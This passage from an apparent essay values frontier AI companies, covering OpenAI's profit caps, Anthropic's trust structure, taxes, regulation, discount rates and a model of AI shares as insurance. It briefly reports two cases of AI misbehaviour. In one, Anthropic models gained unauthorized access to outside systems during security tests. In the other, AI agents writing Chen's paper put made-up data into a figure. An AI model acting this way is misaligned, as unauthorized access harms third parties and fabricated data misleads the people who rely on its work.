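OpenAI once warned investors that they might get nothing back even if it succeeded. According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, the company's website advised them to think of their money as a donation. The investment terms put OpenAI's mission ahead of any duty to make a profit, and early investors accepted the 100-fold profit cap.

Even if the firm became superintelligent and reached the estimated $146 trillion in ten years, someone who bought at $1.5 trillion would make 97 times their money, so a 100-fold cap wouldn't affect them. If the cap were tenfold, all the owners together could receive at most $15 trillion, which would reduce the value of that outcome today from $56 trillion to $5.8 trillion. OpenAI had planned to raise its cap by 20 percent a year from 2025, so by 2035 it would have been about 620-fold and limited almost no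 one's returns.

OpenAI removed the caps on investors' returns in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all owners now hold the same ordinary stock. After the change, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The foundation still appoints the whole board.

When OpenAI restructured, investors gained what its nonprofit gave up. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites his view that a fair exchange would have left it with over half the shares. If so, the other owners hold 74 percent of the company when they should hold less than half, and their stake is worth about one and a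 half times what it should be.

The share count already includes the foundation's 26 percent, so that stake doesn't make other shares worth less than the headline price. But the foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price has slightly more than doubled since October 2025, so it would have to rise about 12 percent a year to reach that level in time, and a new investor who earned 10 percent a year would lose nothing to the warrant.

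OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of shares the warrant covers. If it covers new shares equal to 10 percent of those outstanding, the other owners would lose 6 percent of the value of their shares at a share price thirty times its 2025 level, and less than 1 percent at eleven times. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. That was about 5 percent of the company's value at the time.

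Microsoft has a claim on OpenAI's technology rather than only its profits. Fortune (2025) reports that it keeps access through 2032, including to any models that an independent panel confirms are general AI. If OpenAI reached general AI in 2029, Microsoft could use the same models for three years, so OpenAI would immediately have a well-funded competitor. Microsoft's access would already have ended if general AI took until 2036, as in the ten-year estimates.

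### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic limits its shareholders' power rather than their profits. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds Class T shares and elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore could not elect any directors on their own, even if they bought every Class A share. Neither the Class T shares nor the Class F share carries any right to profits.

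Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic created the Trust because this legal form allows directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the Trust as a "purpose trust", managed to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people.

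The cost to shareholders depends on what the directors do with this freedom. If they spent 10 percent of profits on public causes every year, the shares would be worth 10 percent less. If they held back a new model for three months and rivals did the same, the delay would reduce the shares' present value by 2.4 percent at a 10 percent discount rate. If rivals didn't wait, the firm could lose its whole lead.

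Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The founders and many employees own ordinary shares, so they would lose money along with other investors if the company gave up profits. Their power should therefore reassure shareholders more than it reassures people who rely on the Trust to keep AI safe.

Share prices at other companies help only a little in estimating how much founder control costs shareholders. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that Alphabet's non-voting shares trade at a slight discount to its voting ones. But Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, so an outsider's vote has little influence. The discount measures the value of that weak vote and provides almost no evidence about the cost of having founders in control.

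### Taxes on very large profits

If the US federal tax rate on company profits rose from 21 to 50 percent, a firm would keep 50 cents of each dollar of taxable profit instead of 79, and its value would fall by 37 percent. The $3.5 trillion firm would be worth $2.2 trillion. Governments would have a strong reason to consider such an increase, because they raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which general AI might reduce.

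O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms instead promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The payment would depend on profits as a share of world output. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With today's output of $117 trillion, the firms in the earlier estimates would owe:

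| Firm | Yearly profit | Donation | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just successful enough to justify a $1.5 trillion price | $156 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.25% |
| Sells general AI | $360 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.7% |
| Superintelligent | $5.9 trillion | $950 billion | 16% |

The clause would hardly affect a firm that became as profitable as Nvidia, but it would cut the superintelligent firm's value today from $56 trillion to $47 trillion.

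O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing the clause would be cheap. They estimated an expected cost of less than $1 billion for a hypothetical firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Signing would cost far more now. If investors assume a 10 percent chance of the $56 trillion outcome, signing would cut their expected value by $0.9 trillion. That outcome would still contribute $4.7 trillion in expected value, so the clause alone wouldn't make the shares a bad purchase.

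Taxes might be better overall, according to the proposal itself. The proposal's advantages over taxes are that it needs no political majority and can send money to countries that couldn't tax the firm themselves. But a firm that signed could use accounting tricks to avoid paying, and one that paid in full would have less money to invest than a rival that refused to sign.

### Governments as owners

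In June 2026 President Trump said the US government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting a 5 percent government stake in each leading firm (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50 percent stake.

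If the firm gives the government the shares, the other owners lose 5 percent or 50 percent of their value in every outcome, but they lose nothing if the government pays the market price. For the most optimistic investors, who see a 10 percent chance of the $56 trillion outcome, a 5 percent gift would take $0.28 trillion of that outcome's expected value, less than a third of what the Windfall Clause would cost them.

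Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake would have an incentive to make sure the firms never fail. That could be bad for taxpayers, but the prospect of a rescue would have some value to the remaining shareholders.

Full nationalization wouldn't necessarily ruin shareholders either. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, usually close to the market price. An investor who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would earn 22 percent a year if the government took the firm five years later for $4 trillion. But they would lose any chance of the $56 trillion outcome, so nationalization works like a profit cap set near the firm's market price when the government takes it.

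Porcaro suggests a method that would be cheaper for the government but worse for shareholders. The government could seize only Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares, which control the company but have no claim on its profits, so compensation might be far below the company's full value. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, but the government would decide what the company built and whom it served. Their claim for damages might also be weak, because the prospectus already warns that the Trust may act against their financial interests. Porcaro admits that the approach would be legally novel, that courts might reject it, and that engineers could leave.

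In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

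Anthropic warns in its prospectus of further "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But its quarterly revenue more than tripled during its dispute with the government. Businesses clearly kept buying after the company lost the government's favor, though revenue might have grown even faster without the conflict.

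### Licensing, liability and delay

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require firms to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

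Limits on growth are the largest threat to the superintelligence estimate, because Hashim and colleagues think such limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If the limits delayed the $56 trillion outcome by ten years, it would be worth $22 trillion today, and a permanent ban would make it worth nothing. None of the bills is law, though, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. A firm that expects to automate its research sooner might hurry to do so before the rules took effect.

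Licensing could even raise profits by keeping competitors out. If it delayed general AI by 18 months but preserved the high prices and margins in the original estimate from wages, the firm would be worth $3.0 trillion today, about ten times its $0.29 trillion value with stronger competition. Secrecy can have a similar effect. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had seen the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing models, while open-source developers were mostly left out. This protection would be much weaker if customers could still download foreign models without US regulatory approval.

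Liability is harder for developers to turn into an advantage. State lawmakers were moving away from it in 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on making developers publish their safety plans. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make developers pay when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a claim for $10 trillion costs them no more than a claim that just bankrupts the company. But insurance may not protect the value of their shares. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing damage that makes its shares worthless. Over the ten-year wait, that risk reduces the firm's expected value by about 10 percent. It also makes later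 profits less certain, so investors would pay about 20 times profit instead of 25. Together, these two effects reduce the $3.5 trillion estimate to about $2.5 trillion.

### What a slowdown would cost

Leaders of AI companies have called for pacing development, but Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone, because a pause by one firm would achieve little. A lone pause would also be expensive, since the best open-weight model was only about three months behind.

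A slowdown by every leading firm could benefit shareholders. If two-thirds of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, cutting research compute by a quarter would have saved about $1.7 billion and turned the quarter's operating loss into a profit of about $1 billion. Anthropic wouldn't have lost customers to its rivals if they had all made similar cuts.

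This is also why such agreements are legally risky. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer, and the leaders' calls drew an antitrust suit in September 2026. A government could avoid this problem by ordering the slowdown itself, though it would probably set the pace with little concern for profits. Investors counting on superintelligence within ten years would lose the most from such a slowdown, while those who expect only a large, profitable software company might gain.

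### Why governments might leave shareholders alone

Owners have kept their property through earlier upheavals. The US government took over the railroads in 1917, paid their owners based on past earnings, and returned them in 1920. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, so the calls alone are weak evidence that governments will take control.

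Under these precedents, shareholders' ownership is safer than their profits. During the Second World War, the US taxed "excess" profits at up to 95 percent without taking anyone's shares. American history is also a favorable example, since shareholders in Russian companies lost everything after the 1917 revolution.

A government may prefer to help its leading AI firms because it wants the technology developed at home. When the White House announced its accord with the industry in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up a body that writes their own safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The firms' obligations have so far been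 light. Six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), which is a negligible cost for a firm worth over a trillion dollars.

Anthropic is one of those six companies, and the Pentagon's designation still stands. So a government can cooperate with a firm in one area and punish it in another, and investors can't assume that it will favor the firm they own. A favored firm may also have to give the government something in return, such as a 5 percent stake.

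### Why a share price can ignore extinction

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger, so the length doesn't measure the risk. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger in the prospectus and mentions extinction only briefly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

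The risk of human extinction need not lower the price of an AI firm relative to other investments, because extinction would make them all worthless. Suppose an AI share will pay $200 and a bond $110 if humanity survives. A 20 percent chance of extinction lowers the expected payments to $160 and $88. The share's expected payment is still about 1.8 times the bond's, so the risk gives investors no reason to switch. A 20 percent chance that the AI firm goes bankrupt would also lower the share's expected payment to $160, but the bond would still pay $110, so the share's price relative to the bond could fall.

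Maximizing the share price can lead a firm to the wrong decision. Suppose it must choose between a cautious system that would make it worth $2 trillion and a faster one that would make it worth $5 trillion but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. The second is worth $4 trillion on average, so a board that looked only at the share price would choose it. That calculation treats the deaths of eight billion people as no worse than a bankruptcy. Investors would die too, and most would object if asked. But an investor who sold a few shares would hardly change what the firm did, so each has little reason to accept a lower return.

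Anthropic's Trust and public-benefit status exist partly to let directors pick the $2 trillion system when they face such a choice. In this example, a Trust that worked would cost shareholders an expected $2 trillion and make everyone safer. A high share price could therefore mean that investors don't expect the Trust to interfere.

Smaller disasters affect prices in the ordinary way, because people survive to sue, pass laws and change suppliers. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. A similar incident that caused serious harm could lead to strict rules for every AI company, including competitors that had done nothing wrong.

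### Whether money would still matter

In its early notice, OpenAI also told investors that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported on the warning when investors valued the company at $300 billion. If money became useless, even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's profits would not help investors value its shares.

Money probably wouldn't disappear. Superintelligence could make many goods almost free, but people would still need a way to decide who gets things that nobody can copy, such as a house on a particular beach or an hour with a famous musician. Inflation isn't the main danger for shareholders, because a share is a claim on profits, which can rise along with prices. It would do much more harm to holders of bonds that pay a fixed number of dollars.

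The bigger uncertainty is how much extra money would be worth to shareholders. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If superintelligence made everyone ten times richer, including people who owned no AI shares, a $56 trillion payoff would be worth as much to investors as $5.6 trillion is now. But an investor who lost half their income to AI would value each extra dollar twice as much. Office workers therefore have a better reason to own AI shares than people who live on rent from land, because the shares would pay most if AI made office workers' skills less valuable. Workers without shares would lack this protection, and they could vote to tax shareholders.

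## Weighing the scenarios into one value

To combine the competing arguments about general AI, rivals and governments, an analyst can estimate what a firm would be worth in each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an average to compare with the price. The table does this for the illustrative firm priced at $1.5 trillion, using assumed values and probabilities. The last column shows the annual return over ten years for someone who bought at that price.

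| Scenario | Value today (trillions) | Probability | Contribution (trillions) | Buyer's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | $0.2 | 25% | $0.05 | −10% |
| Ordinary technology giant | $1.3 | 50% | $0.65 | 8% |
| General AI with good margins | $3.5 | 18% | $0.63 | 20% |
| Superintelligent leader whose shareholders keep the gains | $20 | 4% | $0.80 | 43% |
| Superintelligence that pays shareholders nothing | $0 | 3% | $0 | −100% |
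| Total | | 100% | $2.13 | |

The $3.5 trillion comes from the estimate based on the world's wages. The $20 trillion is about a third of the earlier $56 trillion estimate, a reduction that allows for new shares, taxes and rivals. The ordinary giant would make about $135 billion a year a decade from now, slightly less than it would need to justify the price.

On these numbers the firm is worth $2.13 trillion, so a price of $1.5 trillion is a bargain. Yet a buyer at that price has a 78 percent chance of earning less than the required 10 percent a year. Without the 4 percent chance that the firm becomes the leader in superintelligence, the total would be only $1.33 trillion, and the firm would look overpriced.

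### How a few percentage points reverse the verdict

Suppose the analyst becomes less confident that shareholders would keep the gains from superintelligence and moves three percentage points of probability from the $20 trillion scenario to the one that pays nothing. The total falls to $1.53 trillion, and the price looks about right. If the analyst then also moves eight points from general AI to disappointment, the total falls to $1.27 trillion and the price is 18 percent too high.

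Moving one percentage point of probability from one scenario to another changes the total by 1 percent of the difference between their values. Moving a point from ordinary success to disappointment lowers the total by $11 billion, while moving one from the superintelligent leader to superintelligence that pays nothing lowers it by $200 billion. A mistake about who profits from superintelligence therefore matters about 18 times as much as an equally large mistake about ordinary success, for which analysts can at least consult the records of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

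Forecasters have disagreed by far more than a few percentage points about whether AGI will arrive by 2043. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* appeared in 2023. At about the same time, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used another forecast, which put the chance at 45 percent, as the baseline for their calculations. Definitions explain some of the gap, and both numbers predate most of the progress described earlier. But if careful people can differ that much about whether the technology will arrive, nobody can know whether a particular firm has a 1 percent or a 4 percent chance of leading and profiting from it.

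### Why one price fits many beliefs

The same difficulty arises when trying to infer investors' beliefs from the price. Suppose one investor sees a 90 percent chance that the firm becomes a software giant worth $1.65 trillion today, and a 10 percent chance that it is worth $0.15 trillion. Another thinks the firm will probably be worth only $0.1 trillion but sees a 2.5 percent chance of the full $56 trillion. Both would pay about $1.5 trillion, even though the first may never have thought about general AI and the second thinks the existing business is worth only a small fraction of that price.

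Changes in price are just as hard to interpret. On November 24, 2026, Anthropic's shares fell nearly 12 percent by midday to $76, below their IPO price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) identified no clear reason. With about 18 billion fully diluted shares, the company lost roughly $0.2 trillion in value. Under the table's assumptions, investors could cause a fall of that size by shifting one percentage point of probability away from the superintelligent leader scenario, or by shifting 18 points from ordinary success to disappointment.

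Option prices can be used to estimate the chances of different outcomes, which the share price alone doesn't give. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date. US exchanges began offering options on Anthropic on November 23, according to Bulusu (2026), *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*. Suppose the right to buy a share for $200 in two years costs $4.00 and the right to buy it for $210 costs $3.50. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays 50 cents and receives $10 if the share ends above $210. Ignoring interest, these prices imply about a 5 percent chance that the firm will then be worth more than $3.8 trillion. The same calculation at other prices gives the chances of other outcomes.

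That would separate the two investors above, but only if the outcomes they expect affect the share price before the options expire. Most listed options last about three years at most, but the largest payoffs in the table may take ten years. Option prices also depend on how badly people would need the money in each outcome, so the 5 percent is not a pure probability.

### When a small chance of a huge payoff should count

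Nobody can measure the 4 percent chance of a superintelligent leader, but ignoring it means assuming zero, which is also a guess and a more extreme one. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7, and adjusts the probability of the scenario that pays nothing so that the total stays at 100 percent. The firm is worth $1.53 trillion at 1 percent and $2.73 trillion at 7. The average is $2.13 trillion, the same as at 4 percent, so being unsure of a probability doesn't by itself lower the estimate.

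The 4 percent is too high if the guesses behind it are biased toward optimism. People who buy a share mostly think it is worth more than its price, so they are more likely than others to have overestimated the company's chances. This matters most for scenarios with little evidence, because guesses about them vary most. A buyer who believes in the 4 percent should have some idea why more pessimistic investors are wrong.

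Splitting the probability into steps makes it easier to examine. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 35 percent chance that this firm is first, a 70 percent chance that its lead lasts long enough to be profitable, and an 80 percent chance that governments and other claimants leave shareholders most of the gains. Multiplying these gives about 4 percent. If each probability is a quarter lower, the result is 1.2 percent, and the firm is worth about $1.6 trillion, hardly more than its price.

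Splitting an outcome into steps can also make it look too unlikely. Twenty steps at 80 percent each multiply to about 1 percent, but success in one step often makes the next more likely. A firm that builds superintelligence first probably has better researchers and more compute than its rivals, which would also help it stay ahead. The probability of each step therefore has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

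The payoff needs a limit too, or someone could justify any price by imagining a larger one. For a one-in-10,000 chance to add $1 trillion to the estimate, the payoff would have to be worth $10,000 trillion today, about 85 years of current world output. A 4 percent chance of a $20 trillion payoff would add $800 billion, and a payoff of that size is much easier to imagine.

Even if the odds are right, how much to invest depends on the investor's wealth. Suppose halving an investor's wealth would hurt as much as doubling it would help, and the rest of their money earns its normal return. At the table's odds, putting 5 percent of their wealth into the shares is as good as a certain 1.5 percent gain in wealth. Putting in half is as bad as a certain 2.6 percent loss, because the frequent losses are then large enough to outweigh the rare enormous gain. The shares can therefore make sense as a small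 part of a large portfolio, even though it would be reckless for someone to put much of their savings into them.

### How expected growth changes the discount rate

The table discounts every scenario at 10 percent a year. Part of that is the real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation, and AI could change it. Economists often relate this rate to growth with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

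Here ρ is impatience, including the chance of dying before one can spend the money, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Someone who expects to be 30 percent richer next year therefore values a dollar next year at 1/1.3 of a dollar today. With 1 percent impatience, that person will lend only at an interest rate of about 31 percent or more.

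Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates should rise if investors expect extremely rapid growth or human extinction. People who expect to be rich want to borrow and spend now, and people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues imagine a 50 percent chance that humanity dies out next year. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest then repays only $5 on average, so borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

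With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A guaranteed $100 in ten years is worth $74 today at the lower rate and about $7 at the higher one.

Investors who thought such growth was possible but not certain would raise rates by less. In the essay's baseline, there is a 45 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 and, if it arrives, a 15 percent chance that it causes extinction. The 30-year real rate then rises from 2.8 to 5.9 percent, well above actual yields when the essay appeared. A 10 percent chance by 2043 would add only half a percentage point. Changing the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 percent moves the baseline rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so an observer could not tell from a high rate whether investors expected abundance or disaster.

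### Why profits would have to outgrow the economy

Faster growth would raise a firm's profits as well as the discount rate. Suppose a firm makes $100 billion a year today. The table shows what its profit in year ten would be worth now, using the same values of ρ and γ and leaving out any extra return for risk:

| Economy and firm | Profit in year ten | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Economy grows 2% a year, profit keeps pace | $122 billion | $91 billion |
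| Economy grows 30%, profit keeps pace | $1.4 trillion | $93 billion |
| Economy grows 30%, profit grows 10% | $259 billion | $17 billion |
| Economy grows 30%, profit doubles as a share of the economy | $2.8 trillion | $185 billion |

A firm whose profits grow as fast as a booming economy earns eleven times as much as it would with slow growth, but its shares are worth almost the same. The shares gain substantially only if the firm's profits grow faster than the economy. In the same boom, a company whose profits grow 10 percent a year, which would be impressive today, loses most of its value.

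The formula for a steadily growing payout shows why. If profits grow as fast as the economy, subtracting g from the Ramsey rate leaves:

value = next year's payout / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

Growth doesn't affect the share's value when γ is 1, and faster growth lowers it when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, the $1.4 trillion profit in the table would be worth only $12 billion today, compared with $75 billion for the $122 billion profit in the slow-growing economy. Chow and colleagues state this condition backwards, but in their own example, news of faster growth lowers share prices when people strongly dislike uneven consumption, which agrees with the formula.

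A successful frontier firm could still gain, because its profits are now tiny compared with the world economy. The earlier estimate assumed that the superintelligent firm made 5 percent of today's world output, and it used a discount rate suited to today's growth. Raising the firm's profits to match a much larger future economy without also raising the discount rate would make the shares look far too valuable.

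### When growth might not raise interest rates

The Ramsey rule in its simplest form assumes that people know what growth will be. If growth varies, people save more in case things go badly, which lowers the rate. A common version of the rule subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

With γ at 2 and steady growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent. If average growth rises to 5 percent but its standard deviation is 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 3 percent. AI could therefore lower interest rates even while raising average growth, if it also brought a risk of collapse.

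*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If people had ten times as many of today's goods, most would have little use for more money. But if growth brought new goods, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could prevent rates from rising, although expected extinction would still push rates up.

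Inequality could have an even larger effect. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain that this can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and want to save. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates rise instead. That model assumes that a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines how much AI labor it will control. The race for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it.

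A lower safe rate wouldn't necessarily raise share prices, because investors might also require a larger extra return for holding shares. In Maresca's newer model, that extra return rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the general AI firm projected to be worth $9 trillion in ten years is worth $1.5 trillion today instead of $3.5 trillion.

Interest rates might also fail to reflect what some investors expect, because someone who thinks extinction or abundance is near gains little by betting on higher rates. The winnings could arrive when money is no longer useful. That person would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move the market. The bet still makes sense for anyone who expects other investors to change their minds well before the technology arrives.

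### Whether shares pay when investors need the money

A single discount rate also leaves out differences in how much investors would value money in each scenario. In the general rule that Andrews and Farboodi use, an asset's price is the average, across possible outcomes, of M times its payment, where M is what an extra dollar in that outcome is worth to investors today. M is zero after human extinction, so that risk doesn't by itself make shares cheaper relative to bonds. The same would be true of a world so abundant that everyone had all they wanted.

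M can change whether the firm looks overvalued or undervalued, even if expected profits stay the same. Suppose an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to investors in the three scenarios with general AI or superintelligence, because many of them had lost their jobs. Doubling the weights of those scenarios, then rescaling all five weights to add up to 100 percent, raises the firm's value from $2.13 trillion to $2.85 trillion. If AI instead made investors so rich in those scenarios that an extra dollar was worth half as much, the firm's value would be $1.62 trillion. Both calculations assume that the 10 percent discount rate doesn't already account for these differences in what a dollar is worth to investors.

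Economists disagree about which case is closer to the truth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models sudden AI booms that raise productivity, and assumes that wages adjust without friction. Shares then pay most when investors are already rich, which makes the shares less attractive. In the paper's main calculation, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares by about 3 points. If the discount rate in the scenario table rose by the same 3.5 points for ten years, the total would fall from $2.13 trillion to $1.56 trillion.

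### Chen's case for AI shares as insurance

Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assumes the opposite about what a boom would do to investors. *Hedging the Singularity* proposes that people may pay extra for AI shares because the shares would pay off if AI took away their income.

In the model, a typical household buys listed shares, while a group of AI owners holds stakes that the household cannot buy. In a normal year, everyone's consumption grows 2 percent. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the household's share of it. The household then consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before, a drop of 25 percent.

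Listed AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent afterward. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while those of other listed companies rise to 1.2 times. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much to the household once it is poorer. The household bids up the price of AI shares in advance because they pay the most when it most needs money.

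The price of each dollar of yearly dividends then depends on how likely people think the singularity is:

| Chance of a singularity each year | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares per $1 of dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | 0% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1% | 20% | $20.50 | $12.00 |

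At a 1 percent yearly chance, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares per dollar of current dividends. The risk of extinction makes them less valuable as insurance because no shareholders would be alive to collect.

If Chen is right, a high price isn't necessarily a mistake or a bubble. People who buy fire insurance expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, but still have good reason to buy it. An office worker could likewise accept a lower average return on AI shares as insurance. But investors who want a high return have less reason to buy, because the extra price lowers the average return for every buyer, including those who don't need the insurance.

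### Objections to the insurance argument

The extra price depends on the household being unable to buy the AI owners' stakes, such as founders' shares and shares in private companies. If it could buy them, it could insure itself much more fully, and most of the extra price would disappear. Anthropic's listing weakens this assumption. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for individual investors. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy more. The household still can't buy founders' shares, but an ordinary Anthropic share has the same claim on profits.

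OpenAI's shares remain private, though, and Chen also considers companies that don't exist yet. Households can't buy shares in such a company now, even if it eventually takes over most office work.

Many workers also have too little money to insure themselves this way. To make up for $400,000 of lost future pay, a worker would need to invest $300,000 before the firm rose from $1.5 trillion to the $3.5 trillion general AI value. Share prices depend mostly on people with large sums to invest, and AI would probably make many of them richer, so their demand for insurance could be much weaker than that of Chen's typical household.

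If office workers lost their jobs to general AI, shares in the frontier firms that make it might not make up for the loss, because price competition could leave those firms with little profit. A worker who owned only those shares would then lose both a salary and much of their savings. A fund that also held the firms' customers and suppliers would offer better protection.

The way the paper was written is another reason for caution. Chen supplied a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests, and AI agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and revised the paper until it passed most of them. Chen wrote the preface and most of one appendix, chose the best of five drafts, and corrected a few errors by hand. The agents had to remove made-up data from the opening figure in the first round of revisions and again in the fourth. Chen also admits that one of the paper's three propositions, about when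 households would block AI development, is wrong as written because it holds only without extinction risk.

That mistake doesn't affect the main result, and readers can check the calculations regardless of who wrote them. Putting Chen's assumptions into the formula for non-AI shares gives $13.30 at a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, matching the table. The paper's simple formula for AI shares is only an approximation, and it gives about $76, nearly three times the $26.50 in the table. It ignores that AI dividends would rise less in any later singularity once they were already a large part of the total. The $26.50 comes from an exact calculation that allows for this.

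A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on the assumed loss. Chen also considers a singularity that makes the economy ten times larger but cuts the household's share to a twentieth of its earlier level, so its consumption halves. The household then wants the insurance so badly that the model gives no finite price for AI shares without government help. Real investors have limited money, so the model breaks down for large losses.

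Government transfers would reduce the need for such insurance. In the same tenfold boom, a 30 percent tax on the AI owners' consumption would leave the household consuming 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. Investors who expected such a tax would have less reason to pay extra for AI shares today.

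## What bond yields, investment and share prices reveal

Anyone who distrusts their own odds for the scenarios can look at how bond traders, technology companies and stock-market investors use their money. Economists have tried to infer these groups' views on AI from prices and spending.

### How bond yields move when new models appear

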